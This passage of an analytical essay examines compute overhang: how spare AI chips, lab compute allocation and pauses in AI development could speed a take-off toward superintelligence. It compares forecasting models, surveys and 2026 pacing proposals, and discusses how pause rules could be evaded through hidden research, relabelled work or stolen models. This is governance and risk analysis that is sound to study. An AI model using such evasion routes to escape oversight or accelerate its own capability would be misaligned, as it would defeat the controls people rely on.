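But customers would probably not leave those 990,000 chips free for long. Companies already short of compute would order much more AI work if it became a hundred times cheaper. A lab that discovered the method would have its best chance to use the surplus before anyone else learned about the method.

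### One training run against the whole stock

Individual training runs look small next to the world's compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

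On 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, with 40% of that capacity in use, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. The run would therefore have occupied about 0.6% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 8% of Anthropic's, for a month. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, as the largest data center. At the same efficiency, it could finish the run in two days. All 16 million H100-equivalents combined would take a little over four hours, but they can't work together because they are in different places and belong to different companies.

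Kaplan's figures also complicate the claim that training runs are catching up with the supply of chips. By those figures, most Claude models of 2026 took less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022. The world's AI compute grew about 50-fold between the start of 2023 and May 2026, so the share of the world's chips needed to train one of these models has fallen sharply. Other developers have used more compute, and Grok 4 took about 24 times as much as GPT-4. But the evidence for a steady fivefold increase per year was never very precise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the data on the largest recent runs are mostly uncertain, informal estimates, and that the 90% interval for annual growth from 2022 to 2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

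A lab like Anthropic could therefore train a much larger model without buying anything. Its 1.19 million H100-equivalents could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 40 times Kaplan's figure, if one run could use them all. Grace's argument would not lead us to expect such a surplus for training at a company that has money and plainly believes in the value of compute. However, the chips are already in use, and Anthropic may have good reasons for using them as it does. A larger model costs more to run for every customer, and using the compute for experiments may improve the next model more than a larger training run would. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, although he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

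### What labs use their chips for

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute in 2025 to run models, which leaves a little over half for research and training. Research and training had a larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks most of that went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce released models.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares those accounts with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. It finds that, as at OpenAI, final training runs made up less than half of R&D compute spending. The evidence covers only these three companies, and Epoch AI calls it inconclusive on why the share differs between them.

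Dean and Larsen's example report assumes a heavier emphasis on research. The company uses 64% of its compute for work that makes AI more capable, 4% for other research, 4% for checking for misuse, and about a fifth for serving customers. Dean and Larsen intend such reports to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI research. No leading lab has published a breakdown this detailed.

These divisions matter because experiments are the easiest work to stop. They involve no customers or contracts, and the lab already controls the chips. If it ended all research, a company with Dean and Larsen's division could run almost five times as many copies, and OpenAI in 2025 could have run about 2.3 times as many. Either would be a large overnight increase, but the company's research would stop unless the copies continued it.

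Taking over other companies' chips would multiply this gain, because the growth factors in the first table are measured from all of a lab's compute, including chips that aren't running models. A company that runs models on a fifth of its chips and uses a tenth of the world's supply could run at most 5 × 10 = 50 times as many copies, but within days it could get only the fivefold increase from its own chips.

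### Forecasts with the feedback removed

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, has been quite accurate so far about the hardware supply. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold per year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That implies about 51 million at the end of 2026, close to the 53 million that Epoch AI's trends suggest.

Forecasts of take-off usually combine hardware growth with feedback from AI that does research, so to isolate the effect of hardware we have to set that feedback to zero. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models spare compute explicitly. In his model, the compute in the largest training run depends on how much the world spends on chips, how much computation a dollar buys, and what share of the world's chips the run uses. That share starts out tiny, then rises quickly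 to a ceiling once AI is valuable enough to attract much more investment. Better software multiplies the effect of the compute.

Davidson's median forecast was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His central guess was that the later AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective training compute (compute adjusted for better software) as the earlier one. In the full model, AI speeds up research on both chips and software along the way.

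Figures from 2026 give a rough estimate of what remains without that help. Suppose the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold per year and software efficiency grows sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated.

| Share of world compute in the largest run | Time to gain a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6% | 3.4 years |
| Jumps from 0.6% to 20% at the start | 2.1 years |

Using spare compute for training raises training's share of compute 32-fold. This saves about 15 months, after which progress continues at the ordinary rate. A large part of the speed in this kind of model therefore doesn't depend on feedback, but take-off without feedback still takes years. The calculation also overstates the speed possible without feedback, because part of today's software progress already comes from AI assistance. The period it covers ends roughly where Bostrom's take-off begins.

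Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* does cover the period after human level. He puts today's capability at 0, general human-level AI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of current research methods at 1. Without feedback, the equation is:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* × (1 − *x*)²

Here *x* is capability and *r* is research productivity. Progress slows as *x* rises because the remaining improvements are harder to find. With constant *r*, the solution is 1/(1 − *x*) = 1 + *rt*, so human level arrives when *rt* = 1 and superintelligence when *rt* = 4. Getting from human level to superintelligence therefore takes three times as long as getting from today to human level.

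Suppose human-level AI is four years away. A hardware surplus then raises *r* on the day it arrives.

| Increase in research productivity | From human level to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| 10-fold | 14 months |
| 100-fold | About 6 weeks |
| 600-fold | About a week |

Burtsev chose the capability levels for illustration, so the 12 years mean little by themselves, but the ratios are more informative. In this model, a take-off of about a week without feedback would require research to become hundreds of times as productive. That would take an even larger increase in compute if each extra chip helped less than the one before. A leading lab in 2026 could get at most about ten times as much compute.

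Extra compute raises *r* in this model only if human researchers use it for experiments, because the work of AI researchers belongs to the feedback term that we just removed. Burtsev's feedback also has a delay that, much like Ord's minimum time per round, limits how fast the loop can run. If each gain produces another twice as large after a three-month cycle, the gains can double no faster than every three months, however much compute the lab has.

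Chan and colleagues study a feedback loop that runs on software improvements alone. If AI does all AI research and returns to research effort match those found in one study of past progress, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half. They also point out that once research is fully automated, ordinary efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce even without feedback, because the same chips can run more copies. They write that even the current pace would bring a 100-fold expansion within months or years. At the 3.2-fold yearly improvement in running costs cited earlier, this would take four years, or a little over two if the stock of chips also grew 2.6-fold per year.

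MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly base much of their case on existing trends. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. If human effort grows by 4% a year, AI's labor becomes about 21 times as large each year. An AI workforce that had just matched human researchers would soon do far more research than they do, even if no AI had helped to design another. They conclude that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This growth comes from compute and software that people keep adding, and spare compute that already exists when human-level AI arrives would only give it a head start.

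### What experts expect after human level

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The table gives the median probability in three of them.

| Survey | Respondents | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |

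The typical respondent thus considered a take-off of less than two years possible but unlikely. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, while AI Impacts asked about machines vastly better than humans at all professions. AI Impacts also gave the question to only some of its respondents. All three surveys were finished before ChatGPT's release, the last one just before it, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think in 2026.

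The starting points also differ, which matters for the overhang. Müller and Bostrom counted from when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts counted from when machines could do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. An AI that needed a ten-billion-dollar supercomputer for each copy would not meet AI Impacts' condition. By the time an AI did, compute would already be plentiful compared with what it needed, and companies might have spent years using up the surplus.

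None of these questions asked why progress would be fast, so a respondent who expected a million copies of an AI to run on spare servers could give the same answer as one who expected AI to redesign itself. A later AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked some of its 2,778 respondents about the feedback-loop argument, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of those who answered gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The survey had no matching question about spare hardware. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask how far AI would advance in the first month after reaching human level if it did no AI research.

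## Would a pause in AI development build up an overhang?

Grace doubted that much spare compute would remain when AI reached human level, because developers have good reasons to use it sooner. A law against training new models would override those reasons. If chip production and research continued during the ban, labs would have far more compute and better methods when it ended than they had used for their latest models, and they could use both immediately.

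Most of this surplus would go into training. The surplus matters for take-off mainly if the pause starts when AI is already close to human level, because the next model could then be well above that level without anyone having seen models of intermediate ability.

In 2023, OpenAI used a version of the argument to favor building AGI early. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt. He thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly, and he expected an early arrival to make a slow take-off more likely "due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*).

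Some readers of that post found this confusing. One pointed out that labs in 2023 could still greatly expand their use of compute, so AGI that arrived very soon would arrive with plenty of compute to spare. Another took Altman to mean that if work on AGI stopped for ten years, hardware would improve so much that a small cluster or even a laptop might run it. The first reader replied that this confuses a case where labs work steadily and need ten years with one where they stop for ten years and then finish almost immediately. Only the stop clearly builds up surplus hardware, so the argument is a stronger case against pausing than for hurrying. A third reader asked why anyone worried about an overhang would raise money to make more AI chips, as Altman was then doing.

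*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to be launched, given that people will die during a delay but rushing adds risk. It lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In one, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so lifting it sets off explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, by which point nobody can govern it.

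Bostrom doesn't estimate the probability or size of this overhang. In his formulas for the best launch date, waiting only lowers the risk from AI, so the resulting delays don't account for an overhang.

### A three-year pause in numbers

Suppose that the compute available for a lab's largest training run doubles every year, and that better algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year. Governments then ban all models more capable than the current best for three years, but leave chipmakers and researchers alone. At the end, the surplus is:

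2³ × 3³ = 8 × 27 = 216

After a pause, a lab could do a training run equivalent to 216 times its last pre-pause run. This figure depends heavily on what the pause covers.

| What governments stop for three years | Progress during the pause | Surplus at the end |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models only | None | 216-fold |
| Growth in the compute used per training run | 27-fold | 8-fold |
| More capable models and algorithm research | None | 8-fold |
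| More capable models and chip growth | None | 27-fold |
| More capable models, algorithm research and chip growth | None | None |

A limit on compute per training run is much less of a pause than a ban on better models, and it leaves a much smaller surplus because labs can use each new algorithm as soon as they find it. OpenAI suggested a mild version in 2023, in which the most advanced projects would agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

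The rates in this example are conservative. Researchers have measured yearly growth of roughly 2.6-fold in chips and sixfold in software efficiency, which would produce a surplus of about 3,800-fold after three years. But software would probably improve more slowly during a ban, since researchers could test their ideas only in small models. If software improved 1.5-fold a year, the example's surplus would fall from 216-fold to 27-fold.

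According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one before. By that standard, a 216-fold surplus is worth a little more than one generation of models. That would be a large step to take at once, but a single generation is unlikely to get from human level to strong superintelligence unless the new model also speeds up AI research.

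### How long would the surplus take to use?

Suppose the lab's last training run before the pause took 100 days. With 216 times the effective compute, the lab could repeat that run in less than half a day. The table shows how long it would need for the runs it missed.

| Size of run (last one before the pause = 1) | When the lab would have done it without a pause | Time needed after the pause |
|---|---|---|
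| 1 | Already done | 11 hours |
| 6 | After 1 year | 3 days |
| 36 | After 2 years | 17 days |
| 216 | After 3 years | 100 days |

Doing all four in order takes 120 days, so the lab could work through three years of models in four months. Skipping the smaller ones would save only 20 days.

In practice it would probably take longer than four months. The calculation assumes that the new chips are already installed, that methods developed on small models work at full size, and that the lab can spare the chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, and called this "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them for customers and experiments. A year seems a more realistic guess. That would still be a moderate take-off in Bostrom's terms if it started at human level.

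If the lab returns to its old trend at the end of year 4, its model will be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause. The pause delays the models of years 1 to 3, and that delay may be quite valuable, but people then have one year instead of four to study and adjust to the same progress.

### Have other technologies caught up after an interruption?

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for precedents. The graphs came from the group's own case studies and from a database of the costs and output of 135 technologies. He looked for steady progress that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then resumed at an unusually fast pace because an important input had improved in the meantime. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed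 again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other uses. Drivers set a new record in 1947, but large gains came only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, though it didn't quite reach the trend line from the 1920s and 1930s, and then stalled again.

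Optical cables fit the expected curve better, since progress paused and then jumped back to the old trend. But the cause was internal to the technology, because moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth took three simultaneous design changes, while most earlier and later steps took one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

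Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is a cleaner example of a ban that ended. Industry improved a great deal in those years, and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, he allowed that something like an overhang might have occurred in the US Navy between the world wars. But no other great power's navy showed the pattern, and a navy's size depends mostly on how much a country wants to spend on it.

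Heninger concludes that overhangs are at least uncommon, and that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. He offers three explanations:

- Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that passed one usually still exists when it is due to expire. Even when a ban ends, some rules often remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that recombine DNA. A conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before 1974.
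- A ban also drives away investors and talent. Money might return quickly, but students who chose other careers would not.
- If the banned technology was a major customer for its own inputs, those inputs improve more slowly while it is gone.

He adds that supporters of nuclear power hope looser regulation would make plants about ten times cheaper to build, as they were in the 1960s. None expects the millionfold drop implied by extending the 1960s trend to the present.

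This is useful evidence that a jump is not inevitable, but the study contains few real tests. Most of the graphs show no outside interruption, and Heninger doesn't count how many do. In the one case where he found both an outside interruption and a much better input, fast growth followed.

AI also differs from these technologies in ways that could make an overhang either less or more likely. Builders of record-breaking cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so engines kept improving without them. AI labs buy a large share of the world's AI chips, so a pause would slow chip development too. But AI companies would have a very strong reason to use their surplus compute as soon as a pause ended, whereas the most expensive record cars cost tens of millions of dollars and hardly anyone had a reason to build one quickly. A reader of Heninger's study raised what may be the most important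 difference. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop. If AI is limited mainly by compute, a pause in AI research wouldn't stop its main source of progress, which is growth in compute.

### Can a pause be designed to leave less behind?

The simplest reply to the overhang argument is that chipmakers won't keep expanding at the same rate if their best customers can't train new models. In its 2026 commentary *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco treats better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of demand for compute, and expects a slowdown to threaten only the first. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using today's models, and finding new uses for them, if companies stopped building better ones. Chip growth would therefore slow but probably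 not stop. If it fell from 2-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the hardware part of the example's surplus would shrink from 8-fold to 3.4-fold, and the total from 216-fold to 91-fold.

Governments could also limit hardware directly. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, propose ending production of chips suitable for training, while allowing chips that can only run approved models. Some of these would have one model's parameters permanently built into their circuits, so nobody could switch them to a better model. Owners would gradually retire the older chips. The three argue that the supply chain makes this enforceable, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

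They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose a third of the training chips go out of service each year. After three years 30% remain, but if algorithms have become 27 times as efficient, those chips can do about eight times as much useful training as the full stock could before. Retiring hardware therefore keeps the surplus from growing only if algorithm research also slows.

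A government could instead let labs use the surplus gradually. In the example, the largest possible run grows sixfold a year in the long term. If the legal limit starts at the old level and rises 36-fold a year, which is double the ordinary pace on a log scale, labs need three years to get back to the trend. Since the smaller runs take so little time, the main drawback of going in stages is the wait between them, which people could use to test each model. Heninger's first explanation makes this more plausible, because the agency that enforced the pause would probably still exist. But companies would press to use the chips they already owned.

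### Cheating and cheap hardware

All of these designs assume that people obey. Bostrom warns that a pause could push work underground or into the least cooperative countries, and that an exemption for national security could move it to the military. An international agreement might tempt some of its members to cheat.

Large clusters are hard to hide. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that inspectors might never catch someone training a small model on one computer, but a model well beyond today's best would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheater would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were being used for something else. Algorithm research is much harder to police, since a new method can fit in a short document. A country that secretly kept improving its methods for three years would end the pause with a 27-fold advantage on the same number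 of chips. It would get the surplus before the others, whereas everyone would get it at once if all participants complied.

Secret work also gets easier the longer a pause lasts. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train when the pause begins, algorithms improve threefold a year, and compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. The same model would cost about $1.6 million after three years and about $100 after ten. The ten-year figure is only illustrative, because threefold progress might not continue for a decade without large experiments. But it shows why a long pause that allows research to continue could become impossible to enforce.

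In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that the main harm of a hardware overhang is this spread to small teams. He expects it to increase racing and make coordination harder, in addition to the neglect of safety that Bostrom feared from small projects. He considers having large, well-funded labs buy enough hardware to build advanced AI before small teams do, but that could shorten the time left for safety work. Like Sandberg, he suggests slowing hardware progress, but he thinks it is more feasible for cloud companies to deny untrustworthy customers large amounts of compute.

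A rival's progress could also force a country to end a pause early, when its labs have a surplus of compute and little time to use it carefully. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American labs. It predicts that limiting American labs' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If that is right, the United States would have less reason to abandon a slowdown in a panic.

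### The proposals of 2026

The leading proposals of autumn 2026 mostly aim to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

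Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help improve future ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, but Anthropic has so far committed to 14 days. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

At the example's rates, a complete halt would build up a surplus of about 7% after 14 days, 23% after six weeks, and 56% after 90 days. Amodei's waiting period would build up even less, because training and human research continue. It therefore avoids an overhang almost entirely, but mostly because it is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models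 separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of 90 days would add almost a year and a half. Either way, the rule slows the feedback loop but does little about spare hardware.

Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, propose that labs move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, that research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share for serving customers grows to 51% and the share for other research, including safety work, grows to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

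The chips would stay switched on and in the labs' hands, so a company could very quickly move them back to capabilities research. Going from 15% to 66% of its compute would give that research 4.4 times as much. Because the cap is a share of each company's compute, the permitted amount grows with its stock of chips, and the jump stays 4.4-fold whether the cap lasts one year or five. With a fixed limit in FLOP, the jump would grow every year. Labs would also keep training models with whatever methods they found, so few algorithms would go unused. The plan's weak point is verification, since a company could label capabilities research as something else or do it on outside machines. Dean and Larsen want independent auditors to check detailed logs of what every chip is doing, and think that with extra measures the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

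They don't expect one year to be enough, and want governments to use that time to prepare something more durable. One option they name is Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. As Bostrom describes it, the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for in their 2025 book has no end date and covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. That corresponds to the bottom row of the first table, where nothing builds up. But the longer such a ban lasts, the more even slow progress in algorithms would add up. If secret or permitted research still improved them by 1.5-fold a year, the surplus would be 3.4-fold after three years and 58-fold after ten.

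Bostrom prefers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it into full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, stay fairly fast for about another year, and then slow down. The surplus instead grows faster over time, in the example from sixfold after one year to 36-fold after two and 216-fold after three. A short, late pause would therefore get most of the safety benefit while the surplus was still small. But it would also keep a finished system off machines that could already run it, which is a hardware overhang in the original sense. If the pause collapsed or someone stole the model, copying it onto those machines might take only days.
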